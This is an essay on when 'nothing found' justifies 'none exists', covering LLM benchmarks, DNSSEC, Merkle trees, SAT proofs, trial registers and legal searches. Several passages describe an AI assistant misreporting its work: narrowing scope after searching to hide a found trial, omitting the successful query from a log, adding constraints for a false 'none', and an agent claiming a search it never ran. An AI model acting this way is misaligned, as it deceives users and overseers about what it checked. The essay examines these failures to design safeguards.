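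The plain prompt asked whether the absence justified a negative answer but didn't explain when it would. With this prompt, all three models made more over-closure errors than under-closure errors. Telling them to answer "unknown" when uncertain reduced over-closure and increased under-closure in all three. Qwen's over-closure fell by 14 percentage points, but its under-closure rose by 17. Gemma's over-closure also fell by 14 points and its under-closure rose by less than two, so the instruction was clearly worthwhile for Gemma. It made little difference to Haiku's results.

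The models did worst when they had to infer from the type of source whether it was complete. In one pair, the question is whether a conference published a paper with "structured prompt plans" in its title. The three listed titles come from "the master index" of the proceedings in one version and from "the highlights digest", which leaves papers out, in the other. Under the plain prompt, the models correctly answered "unknown" for partial sources of this type only 24.7% (Qwen), 13.1% (Haiku) and 0% (Gemma) of the time. They answered "no" for the complete ones 86.5%, 96.2% and 100% of the time, but Gemma gave that answer for every source, partial or complete.

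When the prompt explained the rule and asked for step-by-step reasoning, the models got both cases right in at least 94.9% of pairs if the source was explicitly described as complete or partial. When the coverage was only implied, the figure fell to between 6.4% and 15.1%. So the models could follow the rule when told what the source covered, but they rarely inferred that a digest or a news bulletin was incomplete.

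Min and colleagues derived the correct answers from how they built the cases and checked a sample by hand. A strict reader might dispute some of the "complete" ones, since three titles from a master index could be an excerpt, but that objection doesn't justify the answers about digests.

### CROWN-QA with real documents

The second part of the benchmark has 533 sets of three cases, based on real conference proceedings and American drug labels. For the proceedings, each question is about the titles in two collections. The model is given the full index of both, the full index of one, or a selection of titles from both. The answer "no" is justified only when the model has both full indexes. The table shows how often each model gave the right answer.

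| Model and prompt | Both indexes in full ("no") | One index in full ("unknown") | Selection from both ("unknown") |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, plain | 35.0% | 93.6% | 73.7% |
| Qwen, rule | 0.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Qwen, rule and reasoning | 88.7% | 99.6% | 66.5% |
| Haiku, plain | 62.8% | 63.2% | 20.3% |
| Haiku, rule | 99.2% | 32.7% | 3.0% |
| Haiku, rule and reasoning | 100.0% | 98.1% | 27.8% |
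| Gemma, plain | 97.0% | 1.1% | 0.8% |
| Gemma, rule | 99.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Gemma, rule and reasoning | 100.0% | 93.6% | 3.4% |

Given the same statement of the rule, Qwen answered "unknown" every time and Gemma answered "no" almost every time. With step-by-step reasoning, all three models usually detected that one of the two collections was missing, but Haiku and Gemma still mostly treated a selection of titles as the whole index.

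The drug labels were easier. One question was whether Section 5 of the atropine label contains the phrase "Impaired Renal Function". The model saw either the whole section, up to the heading of Section 6, or only subsection 5.2. With the rule and reasoning, all three models were right about every subsection and at least 94.8% of the full sections. Numbered headings may help because they show where the quoted text starts and stops and what lies outside it.

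All three models are small. Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-4-12B have about nine and twelve billion parameters, and Haiku is the smallest model in Anthropic's range. Larger models may do much better, and the results don't show how often a leading assistant makes these mistakes. The results are still relevant to larger systems, which often use a cheaper model for routine reading. Yu and colleagues, for instance, use the small model Qwen3.5-Flash to choose which records a second model will examine.

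### A completeness certificate written by the model

Min and colleagues also tried asking for the reasoning in a fixed form. Instead of answering the question, the model filled in three fields:

1. the scope of the question, including the period, population and collection;
2. what the evidence covers, and whether that coverage is complete, partial or unspecified;
3. true or false: the evidence completely covers the question.

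Software then converted "true" to "no" and "false" to "unknown". Min and colleagues call the three fields a completeness certificate. It is weaker than an ordinary certificate because the same model that might be mistaken writes all of it. But the reader can compare two short descriptions, and if the second mentions only the main track, she can see the problem without repeating the search.

The form helped two of the models. Compared with the prompt that stated the rule, Qwen's over-closure fell from 26.9% to 20.4%, with slightly more under-closure. Haiku's under-closure fell from 19.6% to 11.0%, with no change in over-closure. But Gemma's over-closure rose from 44.6% to 55.6%.

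A script compared the fields of each wrong certificate with the correct ones, in order, and recorded the first error.

| Model | Wrong certificates | Question's scope | What the evidence covers | Final true or false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 858 | 24.4% | 50.1% | 25.5% |
| Haiku | 606 | 23.9% | 45.4% | 30.7% |
| Gemma | 1,438 | 26.7% | 72.0% | 1.3% |

Across the three models, the first error in about 60% of the wrong certificates was in the field describing what the evidence covers, which is also the field a user is least able to check from the answer alone. A developer could avoid many of these errors by having the search tool fill in that field, since it can record which index it queried, when, and whether it cut off the results. The model would then only have to compare the scope of the search with the scope of the claim. The operator of the collection would still have to supply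 the completeness statement, and the user would have to trust it unless the operator signs its list in a way that proves what is absent from it.

### Scopes that are true and useless

A system can make almost any absence claim true by choosing a narrow enough scope. Suppose exactly one trial has tested a drug in pregnancy, and it is equally likely to be in any of 1,000 journals. If the system says it searched one of them and found nothing, that claim had a 99.9% chance of being true before anyone looked. But the claim is nearly worthless, because a user who thought there was a 50% chance that the trial existed should change that estimate by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

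A system that chooses its scope after searching can hide what it found. Suppose it searches three databases, finds a trial in one, and reports only that the other two contain none. The report is accurate, and a rater who repeats the two searches will confirm it. If training rewards claims for being true within their declared scope, it rewards this answer as much as an honest one, and the model may well learn to give it.

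The remedy is for someone else to set the scope of the question before the search begins. Wu and colleagues cover part of this by requiring assessors to declare the scope and the required records before the assessment. Assessors can't choose afterwards whichever interpretation needs the fewest records, or end the period under review early because the later records are missing. But the declaration doesn't have to come from a different person, so a system could still choose a narrow scope in advance.

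The same system shouldn't describe the question's scope either. It could narrow "Has anyone tested this in pregnancy?" to "Has anyone published a randomised trial of this in English since 2020?" and answer the narrower question correctly. About a quarter of the wrong certificates in CROWN-QA began with an error in the question's scope, even though those models had no incentive to make one.

For questions about drugs, a hospital librarian could list the registers, languages and years that every search must cover. A grader would give no credit for a "no" if the declared scope left out anything on the list. The user could add to the list, but she often can't write it herself because she also needs help working out where trials might be. Whoever writes the list shouldn't benefit from keeping it short. For example, a vendor that advertises how many questions its assistant gives a definite answer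 to would have a reason to leave out the slow and obscure registers.

Searching a fixed list of registers can't guarantee finding the trial, because it may not be in any of them. The assistant should report what it searched, what the question covers, and the difference between the two: "None of the four required registers had a matching record on 1 March. Your question also covers unpublished trials, which I could not search." If the assistant had searched only one of the four, its statement would look the same, and detecting the omission would require a log of its queries.

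## Where an absence can be proved outright

The Domain Name System (DNS) is the directory computers use to look up the network address of a name such as example.org. Each operator keeps the list of names for its own part of the directory, called a zone. When somebody mistypes a name, the operator's server replies that the name doesn't exist. An attacker who intercepts the traffic could send the same reply about a real bank's name, and the customer's computer couldn't tell that it was false. DNSSEC, a set of security extensions to DNS, lets the computer require proof that a name doesn't exist, and that proof fits in one short message.

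### A signed gap between two names

*Authenticated Denial of Existence in the DNS* (Gieben and Mekking, 2014) explains the method with a zone that holds three names. Before anyone queries the zone, the operator sorts the names and signs a record for each one that gives the next name.

| Name | Next name |
|---|---|
| example.org | a.example.org |
| a.example.org | d.example.org |
| d.example.org | example.org |

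The last record points back to the first, so together the records account for the whole zone. Suppose a resolver, the program that looks up names on a user's behalf, asks for b.example.org:

1. The server returns the second record with its signature.
2. The resolver uses the operator's public key to check that the operator signed this record and that nobody has altered it.
3. The resolver compares the names. Since b comes after a and before d, and the zone has no name between those two, b.example.org doesn't exist.

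The server also sends the first record, which rules out a wildcard, an entry that answers for every name not otherwise listed.

Here a quotation does certify an absence, because the operator has committed to the whole list and the second record covers every possible name between a and d.

Simpler designs don't work as well. If the operator signed a general message meaning "no such name", an attacker could record it and replay it in answer to any query, including one about the bank. If the server signed a separate denial for each query, every server would need the operator's private key. Gieben and Mekking add that the larger servers handled between 2,000 and 6,000 queries a second, faster than the hardware available before 2000 could sign. The operator can instead sign the gaps in advance, on a machine not connected to the Internet. An attacker can still replay the gap between a and d when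 somebody asks for c, but that does no harm because c doesn't exist.

The record also has all the parts of a declared scope. The collection is the zone, and the matching rule is a fixed way of sorting names. *Resource Records for the DNS Security Extensions* (Arends, 2005) sets out this rule, which compares the parts of each name from right to left and ignores capitalization. The date comes from the signature's validity period, which in one of Arends's examples runs from 20 February to 22 March 2003. If an operator added b.example.org the day after signing, an attacker could keep replaying the old record of the gap until the signature expired, so a cautious operator keeps the validity period short.

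### Keeping the list private

A proof that a name is absent reveals two entries if it identifies the name's neighbours. Laurie, Sisson and colleagues point out in *DNS Security (DNSSEC) Hashed Authenticated Denial of Existence* (2008) that anyone can copy an entire zone by asking for names that don't exist and noting the neighbours. Spammers could use the copy to guess e-mail addresses, and many registries forbid copying because they may have a legal duty to protect their customers' details.

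NSEC3, the version that Laurie and colleagues designed, sorts hashes instead of names. A hash function turns any text into a random-looking string of fixed length, and nobody knows a practical way to reverse a good one. The server returns two neighbouring hashes, and the resolver hashes the name it asked for and checks that the result falls between them. Anyone can still hash a list of likely names and look for matches, so NSEC3 hides names only from people who can't guess them.

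NSEC3's Opt-Out option saves work for operators of very large zones by letting them leave out names that lead to zones without DNSSEC. A gap marked with the Opt-Out flag may therefore contain such names, and the record can't establish whether they exist. Its signature is still valid, so a resolver that ignored the flag could take the record as proof that an existing name is absent.

*Compact Denial of Existence in DNSSEC* (Huque, Elmerot and Gudmundsson, 2025) describes a newer standard that reveals no neighbours. The server signs a record on demand, and the gap runs only from the requested name to the next name that could exist. A special marker indicates to the resolver that the requested name itself doesn't exist. The drawback is that the private key has to be on a server that attackers can reach.

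Signing on demand also makes the signature weaker evidence. With the original method, an outsider could collect every record and check that the gaps fit together into one list. A server that signs on demand never commits to such a list, so the resolver has only the operator's signed statement about one name. An intruder who took over the server could sign a denial that any name in the zone exists.

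### A million entries and twenty hashes

A Merkle tree commits an operator to a whole list with a single signature. For a register of a million trials, the operator hashes each record, then joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, repeating this until one hash, called the root, is left. That takes 20 rounds, because 2²⁰ is slightly more than a million. The operator then signs and publishes the root, which would change if anyone altered a single record.

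To prove that a record is in the register, the operator supplies the record and the 20 hashes it is combined with on the path to the root. The reader recomputes the root and compares it with the published one. The operator can also prove an absence if the records were sorted before the tree was built. According to *Authenticated Key-Value Stores with Hardware Enclaves* (2019), the proof then consists of two such paths, for the records just before and just after the missing item. The paths also fix the positions of the two records, so the reader can check that they are neighbours. With 32-byte hashes, the two paths take up less than 1.3 kilobytes. A register of a billion trials would need only ten more hashes per path.

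One path through the tree is enough to prove an absence if each leaf records a gap between two values. *Verifiable Light-Weight Monitoring for Certificate Transparency Logs* (2017) illustrates this with the serial numbers of revoked website certificates. A leaf containing *a* and *b* means that the issuer has revoked *a* but none of the numbers between *a* and *b*.

These proofs assume that the operator sorted the list correctly. Suppose the register is in alphabetical order by drug, except that the operator has put the ibuprofen trial at the end, after zidovudine. Hydralazine and insulin are now neighbours, so the operator can give one reader a proof that the register has no ibuprofen trial and another reader a proof that it has one, and both proofs match the same root.

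*Secure History Preservation Through Timeline Entanglement* describes how Buldas and colleagues closed this loophole with a different tree. Every node of their tree holds a record, including those in the middle. A reader looking for ibuprofen starts at the root and goes one way if ibuprofen comes alphabetically before the record there and the other way if it comes after. For a given root hash, she can follow only one path, and it leads either to the ibuprofen trial or to a dead end. An operator who hid the trial on another branch could no longer prove to anyone that it was in the register.

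The reader still has to trust the operator on two points. The operator might sign two different roots and show one to sponsors and the other to the public, but readers can catch this by comparing the roots they were given. The operator or a sponsor might also never have entered the trial, and readers have no similar check for that. The tree can prove that a trial is missing from the list, but it can't prove that the list is complete.

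The operator also has to sort the list by whatever the user asks about. If a register is sorted by trial number, the operator can prove that it has no trial with a particular number, but users rarely need to know that. To prove that it has no trial of a drug in pregnant women, the operator would need an index sorted by drug and type of patient, and a clerk or a language model would have to assign each trial to a category. If either filed a trial under "adults" and overlooked that some of the participants were pregnant, the proof of absence would still pass every check.

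### Lam's problem

Mathematicians can sometimes prove an absence by checking every possibility, because the definition of the problem provides the complete list. Lam's problem, a famous case, concerns projective planes, which are arrangements of points and lines in which any two points lie on exactly one line and any two lines cross at exactly one point. A plane of order *n* has *n* + 1 points on every line and *n*² + *n* + 1 points in total, with the same number of lines. The plane of order two has seven points and seven lines. Planes exist for every order that is a power of a prime number, and a theorem rules out order six. Ten is the smallest order that theory does not settle.

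A plane of order ten could be written as a table with 111 rows for the lines, 111 columns for the points and a 1 wherever a point lies on a line. If somebody produced one, a computer could check all 6,105 pairs of rows, and as many pairs of columns, almost instantly. But there are 2^12,321 ways to fill in the table with zeros and ones, so nobody could try them all.

Theory greatly reduced the work. In 1974 J. L. Carter showed that any plane of order ten would have to contain at least one of three special patterns. Computer searches ruled out the first in 1973 and the second in 1986. The third was much harder, and *A SAT-based Resolution of Lam's Problem* (Bright, Cheung and colleagues, 2020) describes how Lam, Thiel and Swiercz ruled it out in 1989. There are 66 essentially different ways to fill in one corner of the table. Mathematical arguments eliminated 21 of these, and the researchers'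 programs extended the other 45 to some 640,000 larger pieces, none of which could be completed. The search took about 27 months on a VAX minicomputer and three months on a Cray supercomputer. In 2011 D. J. Roy repeated it with independent software, using about 27 months of processor time on desktop computers, and also found no plane.

Two independent searches reached the same result, but both used specially written programs, and neither left anything that an outsider could check without trusting those programs. Bright and colleagues therefore translated the problem into logical formulas, with one variable for each relevant cell of the table. They gave the formulas to general-purpose programs called SAT solvers, which look for values of the variables that make a formula true and can write out a proof when there are none.

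The solvers found no plane either, but Bright and colleagues counted 639,075 larger pieces, whereas Lam and his colleagues had counted 639,624. The totals differ by less than a tenth of one per cent because larger errors in opposite directions partly cancel. The 1989 count is too high in seven of the 45 cases, which would be harmless if the program had only counted some equivalent pieces twice. In another case it is too low, at 5,958 instead of 8,040. If the program never examined the other 2,082 pieces, it could have missed a plane that contained one of them.

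Bright and colleagues couldn't find out what had gone wrong, because the code and data from the earlier searches no longer exist. Roy's total agrees with neither of the others. As far as anyone can tell, all three searches reached the right answer, but for thirty years mathematicians relied on a search that may have skipped a quarter of one case. Getting the same "none" from a second search did not reveal this. The discrepancy came to light only because Lam and his colleagues had published their intermediate counts.

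### Checking a proof of unsatisfiability step by step

A SAT solver's proof is a list of new constraints that ends in a contradiction. A separate program, the checker, confirms that each constraint is safe to add, meaning that it can't turn a satisfiable formula into an unsatisfiable one. Heule, Kullmann and Marek (2016), in *Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer*, give a small example, shown here with different letters:

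1. *w* or *x* or not *y*
2. not *w* or not *x* or *y*
3. *x* or *y* or not *z*
4. not *x* or not *y* or *z*
5. *w* or *y* or *z*
6. not *w* or not *y* or not *z*
7. not *w* or *x* or *z*
8. *w* or not *x* or not *z*

The solver's proof adds "not *w*", then "*x*", then a contradiction. The checker takes them in order, from the hardest for a human reader to follow to the easiest.

To add "not *w*", the checker has to show that if any solution has *w* true, switching *w* to false gives another solution. The switch could make only clauses 1, 5 and 8 false, and each of them only if *w* was the one thing making it true.

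- Clause 1 relies on *w* only if *x* is false and *y* is true. Clause 6 then forces *z* to be false, and clause 7 fails.
- Clause 5 relies on *w* only if *y* and *z* are false. Clause 7 then forces *x* to be true, and clause 2 fails.
- Clause 8 relies on *w* only if *x* and *z* are true. Clause 2 then forces *y* to be true, and clause 6 fails.

So no solution relies on *w* being true, and the checker can assume that it is false.

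**Adding "*x*".** Suppose *x* is false as well. Then *y* must be false by clause 1 and *z* must be false by clause 3, so clause 5 fails. Therefore *x* must be true.

With *w* false and *x* true, clause 8 forces *z* to be false and clause 5 forces *y* to be true. Clause 4 then fails, so the formula has no solution.

The checker repeatedly looks for a clause with only one way left to be true, fills in that value and stops when a clause fails. Because it never has to guess, it can be far simpler than a solver. It will reject a faulty proof whatever bug or trick produced it, so the reader doesn't need to trust the solver.

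### Two hundred terabytes

Such a proof can be easy to check at every step and still be enormous. Heule and colleagues asked whether one can divide the whole numbers from 1 to *n* into two groups so that neither contains a Pythagorean triple (three numbers with *a*² + *b*² = *c*², such as 3, 4 and 5). This is possible up to 7,824, and a computer can check a suitable division in a second. No such division exists for the numbers up to 7,825, and the proof is almost 200 terabytes long. Reading it at 100 megabytes per second would take more than three weeks.

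Finding the proof took about 35,000 hours of processor time, and checking it took about 16,000. Since the proof was too large to share, Heule and colleagues published a 68-gigabyte file of instructions for reconstructing it. Anyone who uses the file needs about 13,000 hours of processor time to rebuild the proof before checking it. The file is a certificate in the sense that a checker needn't trust the people who found the proof, but rebuilding and checking the proof takes not much less processor time than finding it did.

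The proof for the third pattern in Lam's problem is about 121 terabytes. Checking it took about 33,000 hours, roughly twice as long as the search. The second pattern was easier, with about one terabyte of proofs, according to *Unsatisfiability Proofs for Weight 16 Codewords in Lam's Problem* (2020).

A search this large also has to be split into parts, so somebody must prove that no part is missing. Heule and colleagues divided the Pythagorean problem into a million cases. *Efficient Certified Resolution Proof Checking* (2016) describes a second check of the result, using a checker that its developers had proved correct. This check took 12 minutes to confirm that the million cases covered every possibility and 2,608 days of processor time to confirm that none had a solution. The 12-minute step in effect proved that the search was complete, and no literature search has such a proof.

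Readers still have to trust the translation. The checker shows that a formula has no solution, but a person has to make sure that the formula expresses the original question. The formula for the Pythagorean problem comes from a 19-line program, which a careful reader can check by hand. Lam's problem leaves much more to trust. Bright and colleagues say that theirs isn't a fully formal proof, because nobody has verified the scripts that generate the formulas, and no computer has checked Carter's theorem and some of the other mathematics behind them. An error in the scripts or the mathematics could leave Lam's problem unsettled even if the formulas have no solution.

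An AI system that reports "no counterexample exists" for a finite problem can use the same method. The user can run the checker herself, or have someone she trusts run it, so the check doesn't depend on the system's honesty. She should still look closely at the formula, because a dishonest system could get a false "none" by adding a constraint that rules out the real solutions.

### Registers that people have to enter

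No formula determines which trials people have run, so the nearest equivalent for studies is a register that everyone must use. How good such a register can be depends on what happens to items that people fail to enter.

In DNS, a name that the operator leaves out doesn't work, so for practical purposes it doesn't exist. Some public registers come close to this. A buyer of registered land in England doesn't become its legal owner until the Land Registry has registered the transfer, so a search that doesn't find her name is very strong evidence that she isn't the legal owner. A clinical trial is different because it can take place without being registered.

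Since 2005 the leading medical journals have required trials to be registered as a condition of publication. An American law of 2007 requires the sponsors of many drug and device trials to enter them in ClinicalTrials.gov, a public register, but exempts the small early studies known as phase 1 trials. So even if every sponsor obeyed the law, a complete copy of the register would not cover every trial.

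In a 2009 *JAMA* paper, Sylvain Mathieu and colleagues tested how well the journals' rule was working. They looked for the registrations of 323 randomised trials in cardiology, rheumatology and gastroenterology published in journals in 2008, and found that 89 of them (28%) had none. Even a perfect search of the registers would have found only 72% of these trials. If a trial had a 50% chance of existing before such a search, finding nothing would leave a 22% chance that it existed.

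Registration has probably improved since 2008, and some of those trials may have begun before the journals changed their rules. But the sample could also make the registers look more complete than they were, because it consisted of published trials, whose investigators had a reason to register. It could not include trials that were neither registered nor published, which are the ones a user most needs a register to list.

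Trial results are missing more often than the trials themselves. Nicholas DeVito, Seb Bacon and Ben Goldacre reported in *The Lancet* in 2020 on 4,209 trials whose sponsors were legally required to post results on ClinicalTrials.gov. Only 41% of the trials had results posted within the one-year deadline, and 64% had results posted at all. An AI system that finds a trial in the register without results can't conclude that the trial has none, let alone that the drug didn't work.

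A trial register would be more trustworthy if the people who filled it had nothing to gain from leaving trials out. Ethics committees have to approve most trials before they start. If they sent each approval straight to the register, a sponsor could no longer keep a trial out by not reporting it. The operator could then sign the list as a Merkle tree and give anyone a short proof that a trial was not on it. Users would have to trust the committees instead of the sponsors, and they would still learn nothing about trials that went ahead without approval.

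Legal precedents are in some ways easier. The English Court of Appeal has numbered its judgments within each year since 2001, so a law library that holds numbers 1 to 411 and 413 onwards can tell that it may be missing number 412. Like the signed gaps in DNS, the numbering shows where an item should be. But it covers only judgments that received a number, and someone still has to read them to find out whether any enforced a clause like the user's.

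## Search logs as evidence

For most drugs and most kinds of contract clause, nobody has a complete list of the trials or judgments. An assistant asked about them has to search, and the user has to decide how far to trust the search. A query log helps by recording the sources searched, the exact queries, the times and the results. The user can then see whether the assistant searched only one of four required registers, or never tried the drug's brand name.

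A log without a relevant result bears on three separate claims.

| Claim | What supports it | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant ran these queries and got these results | the log, and a rerun of some of the queries | the assistant may have invented an entry |
| The log leaves nothing out | a second record of the searches that the assistant can't alter | the assistant may have searched by a route that neither record covers |
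| These were the right queries | the judgement of someone who knows the subject, and tests on known items | the trial may use words that nobody thought of |

Omitting a query from a search log does more harm than listing one that was never run. If a reviewer runs the listed query and also gets nothing, the result stands even if the assistant made the entry up. But an assistant might run thirty queries, find a trial with one of them, and hand over a log of the other twenty-nine, all of which would pass a rerun.

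Experienced searchers can be badly wrong about whether they chose the right queries. In 1985 David Blair and M. E. Maron reported on a large lawsuit in which lawyers searched about 40,000 documents by computer. The lawyers searched until they believed they had found at least 75% of the relevant documents, but Blair and Maron estimated that they had found about 20%. One reason was that people writing about the accident at issue often called it an "event", a "situation" or a "difficulty". The lawyers could have kept a complete and accurate log of their searches and still missed most of the relevant documents.

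### Systematic reviews

A systematic review, which gathers the research on a question by a stated method, comes with a kind of query log. *PRISMA-S* (Rethlefsen, Kirtley and colleagues, 2021) lists sixteen items that this log should contain. Seven cover where the reviewers looked, including databases, trial registers, websites, reference lists and people they wrote to. Others cover the date of each search, limits such as language, the number of records from each source, and whether another specialist checked the search. The central item is every search strategy, "copied and pasted exactly as run".

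The checklist guides how authors report a search, not how they conduct it, so authors who searched one database for a single misspelt word could satisfy every applicable item.

Few authors report even that much. In *Systematic review search strategies are poorly reported and not reproducible*, Rethlefsen, Brigham and colleagues (2023) randomly sampled 100 medical reviews, which described 453 database searches in total.

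| Reported in full | Share of the 453 searches |
|---|---|
| Number of records found | 49.9% |
| Name of the database and its platform | 47.2% |
| Full search strategy | 29.4% |
| Exact date | 22.7% |
| Limits and restrictions | 22.1% |
| All six items that the researchers checked | 4.9% |

They then tried to repeat the searches. Only 47 of the 453, or 10.4%, gave a number of records within 10% of the original. That figure counts every search they couldn't compare as a failure. The reviews described 162 of these in too little detail for anyone to attempt a repeat. Others wouldn't run, needed an expert to fill in or repair part of the search, or had no original count. Of the 88 searches they could compare, 53% came within 10%, three matched exactly, and six were off by more than 1,000%. Only one of the hundred reviews met the standard for all its searches. Nearly all the reviews appeared in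 2021, the year the checklist came out, so reporting may have improved since.

Full reporting doesn't completely solve the problem. In *Evaluation of the replicability of systematic reviews with meta-analyses*, Hamilton, McKenzie and colleagues (2026) chose ten reviews with a full published search strategy for every database. Two information specialists, each with more than 25 years' experience, independently repeated the searches. Both could run 45 of the 46, but their result counts differed from the original by more than 10% in 58% and 49% of the comparisons, and from each other by that much in 14 of 45. Hamilton and colleagues mostly suspect syntax errors, unreported limits, and differences between platforms and their default settings.

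They add that inconsistencies seldom changed a review's result meaningfully. This gives little reassurance about absence claims, because the team recalculated the results from articles that the original reviewers had already found, so discrepancies in the searches could not affect them. Missing one trial also changes a pooled average of ten others very little, but it makes a claim that no such trial exists false.

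Some authors can't report their search because they didn't keep a usable record of it. Qian, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Manifest-Assisted Retrieval in Artificial Intelligence Search*, studied llms.txt, a file in which a website can describe itself and suggest pages to AI systems. They wanted to know whether reading the file, with everything else held constant, changes how secure or useful a system's answers are. None of the sources they retained had isolated that effect. They made no broader claim because they had no usable record of the database names, the exact search strings or the number of papers they had rejected.

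That is the honest way to report it, but it leaves very little of the claim. Their initial audit held 39 sources, and a reader can't tell whether a fortieth would have answered the question. A targeted update in October added two directly relevant sources, but neither settled the matter. An AI assistant can easily avoid this problem, because the software that sends its queries can save each one with its results. Saving the results is especially important for web searches, because the same query may return different pages the next day.

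### What US courts ask of a government agency

Under the US Freedom of Information Act, anyone can request records from a federal agency. If the agency replies that it has none, the requester can sue, but a judge can't go through the agency's files. American courts therefore decide whether the search was adequate, not whether other documents might exist, a standard that a federal appeals court stated in 1984.

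The usual standard for an adequate search comes from *Oglesby v. the United States Department of the Army* (Wald, 1990). Carl Oglesby had asked several agencies for records on Reinhard Gehlen, a Nazi spy chief, and the State Department replied that it had found none. According to the Department of Justice, the appeals court treated this "no record" reply as an adverse decision that Oglesby could challenge, and sent the case back for further proof that the search was adequate. The court held that an agency has to search in good faith by methods likely to produce the records. The agency can show this with a reasonably detailed affidavit, a sworn statement that gives the search terms and the type of search and affirms that the agency searched all files likely to hold the records. Judges still apply this test, and in *Hall et al v. Central Intelligence Agency* (2022) the trial court repeated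 that its purpose is to let the requester challenge the search and the court assess it.

The affidavit states that all the likely files were searched, and the requester may dispute this with other evidence. Such disputes can last for years. In *Oglesby v. United States Department of the Army*, the D.C. Circuit found in 1996, six years after its first ruling, that the Army and the CIA had still not justified their searches.

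The FBI's account of its search had a similar flaw in *Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press v. Federal Bureau of Investigation*, decided in 2017. In 2007, agents trying to trace the sender of bomb threats to a school near Seattle had posed as the Associated Press and sent him a link that installed tracking software. Journalists later requested records of this and similar operations. The FBI said in response to one request that it had no relevant records, but it found and released some after the journalists sued. Its declarations named the divisions that had searched and said they had "completed" the work. The appeals court reversed the lower court's judgment for the FBI because the declarations did not describe how the divisions had searched or which terms they had used.

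Government lawyers argued that the request was too vague for the earlier rules on search terms to apply. The court replied that this did not affect whether the FBI could describe what it had done. If good terms were hard to find, the FBI could have explained why and how it had tried to solve the problem.

A search can be well recorded and still be unlikely to find anything, as one of the FBI's searches shows. The FBI searched the index for "media impersonation" and for the name of the tracking software, and found nothing. Its declaration gave the terms and the result, as a log should. But an official had already explained that agents were highly unlikely to index files under the name of a technique such as impersonating journalists. By the FBI's own account, then, the search for "media impersonation" had little chance of success. The court didn't rule on whether the search as a whole was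 adequate.

Judges are stricter about disclosure than about the choice of search terms. FOIA Wiki's *Sufficiency of an Agency's Search* describes some deference to agencies on terms, but it also reports a case that the Interior Department lost after looking for records on the ethics of senior officials without searching its own inspector general's office, which was known for investigating them. The Department of Justice's *Hall v. CIA* (2022) summarizes a ruling on records of prisoners of war and the missing in Vietnam. The judge accepted the CIA's terms because they seemed more than likely to identify the documents. The CIA had argued that narrower terms might have left some out.

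An official who lies in such an affidavit can face prosecution. Users of an AI assistant have no equivalent protection unless its vendor takes responsibility for the log.

### A clerk's certificate that no record exists

Courts also accept failed searches as evidence in ordinary trials. The rules against hearsay normally exclude written statements by people who don't testify, but Federal Rule of Evidence 803(10) makes an exception for testimony or a certificate that a diligent search failed to find a public record. A party can use this evidence to prove that the record doesn't exist, or that an event didn't happen if a public office regularly kept records of such events. A prosecutor might use such a certificate to show that a man who returned to the United States after deportation had no permission to do so.

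The search has to be diligent, and a certificate may show that it wasn't. In *United States v. Yakobov* (1983), officials certified that the defendant had no licence to deal in firearms, but they had searched under misspellings of his name. An appeals court held that the trial judge should therefore have excluded the certificate. The error was visible only because the certificate included the names they had tried.

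In *Melendez-Diaz v. Massachusetts* (2009), the Supreme Court restricted the use in criminal trials of certificates stating that a search found no record. The case concerned laboratory certificates identifying a substance as cocaine, and the majority held that the defendant had a constitutional right to question the analysts. It compared them to a clerk who certifies that she searched for a record and did not find it, whom a defendant may also question. A clerk who only certifies a copy of an existing record does not have to appear.

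This distinction matches the difference between presence and absence. Anyone can compare a copy with the original, but to test a failed search, the defence has to ask the clerk which index she used, under which spellings, and what the index leaves out. Since 2013, the rule has required prosecutors to give notice at least 14 days before trial if they want to use such a certificate. If the defendant objects in writing within seven days, the prosecutor generally has to call the witness. Civil cases don't have this requirement.

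### "There is no precedent"

Suppose a software seller's contract lets it switch off the program if a customer pays late, and the customer's lawyer asks an AI research tool whether any appeal court has enforced such a clause. The tool searches for "remote shutdown clause", finds nothing relevant and answers that there is no precedent. But judges and lawyers have called the practice "electronic self-help" and the software a "disabling device" or a "time bomb", so a relevant judgment might not contain the word "shutdown".

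The choice of database also matters. In a 2017 study, Susan Nevelow Mart compared the top ten results of identical searches in six legal databases. On average, 40% of the cases appeared in only one database, and about 7% appeared in all six. A log of the first ten results from one database is therefore weak evidence of what a lawyer would have seen in another.

AI research tools add their own errors. In 2024, Varun Magesh and colleagues at Stanford put more than 200 questions to products from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, and found false or wrongly sourced statements in 17% to 33% of the answers, depending on the product. They traced some of these errors to searches that had missed the most relevant authority. The vendors have since changed their products, and the study measured errors in answers rather than how often the tools missed precedents, but its findings still give a lawyer good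 reason to ask for the search log.

For this question the log should list the courts and years searched, whether the collection includes unpublished opinions, and the alternative terms tried. It should also include a search that starts from the closest known case and follows later judgments that cite it, which doesn't depend on the judges' vocabulary. The lawyer will probably learn most from the list of near misses. Whether a judgment about a leased computer counts as a precedent for a software licence is a legal question, and she can't decide it herself if the tool rejects the judgment without listing it.

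### GroundEval's Silence track

*GroundEval* (Flynt, 2026) describes a test in which software grades AI agents working with a company's records by their logs as well as their answers. A question in its Silence track might ask whether anyone wrote a report on a particular customer complaint. The test's specification pairs an event with the response that should follow it and lists the places where that response would appear. If there was no response, the correct answer is "no", but the agent must also have checked those places.

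The answer counts for 30% of the score and the path for 70%:

score = 0.3 × answer + 0.7 × path

An agent that correctly answers "no" after checking hardly any of the places might get 1 for the answer and 0.2 for the path, for a total of 0.44. The low mark makes sense because the agent would have given the same "no" if the report had been in one of the places it skipped. The software also multiplies the score by (1 − *v*)², where *v* is the rate at which the agent broke rules on access and dates.

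Flynt tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro on a simulated company with 22,530 events over 60 days. One question was whether anyone had created a company wiki page involving an employee called Jamie on 2 March. The page existed and was one of eleven items on the list for that question. The agent never opened it and answered that nobody had created one. It scored 0 for the answer, 0.273 for the path and 0.191 overall.

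Two other models, acting as judges, scored the same answer 0.9 and 0.85. One of them credited the agent with having checked "all Confluence activity on that date" (Confluence is the wiki). The comparison is uneven because the judges saw only the question and the agent's answer, not its log. It shows that a fluent description of a search is poor evidence that the search took place, but not that a model with the log would make the same mistake. The path score is a little puzzling because it equals three elevenths, as if the agent had covered three of the eleven items, but Flynt elsewhere puts its coverage at zero.

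Over all 39 Silence questions, the agent's answers averaged 0.359 when it could search and 0.487 when it had no tools and had to guess. This was a small test of one model, but it fits the earlier finding that unsuccessful searches can make answers worse.

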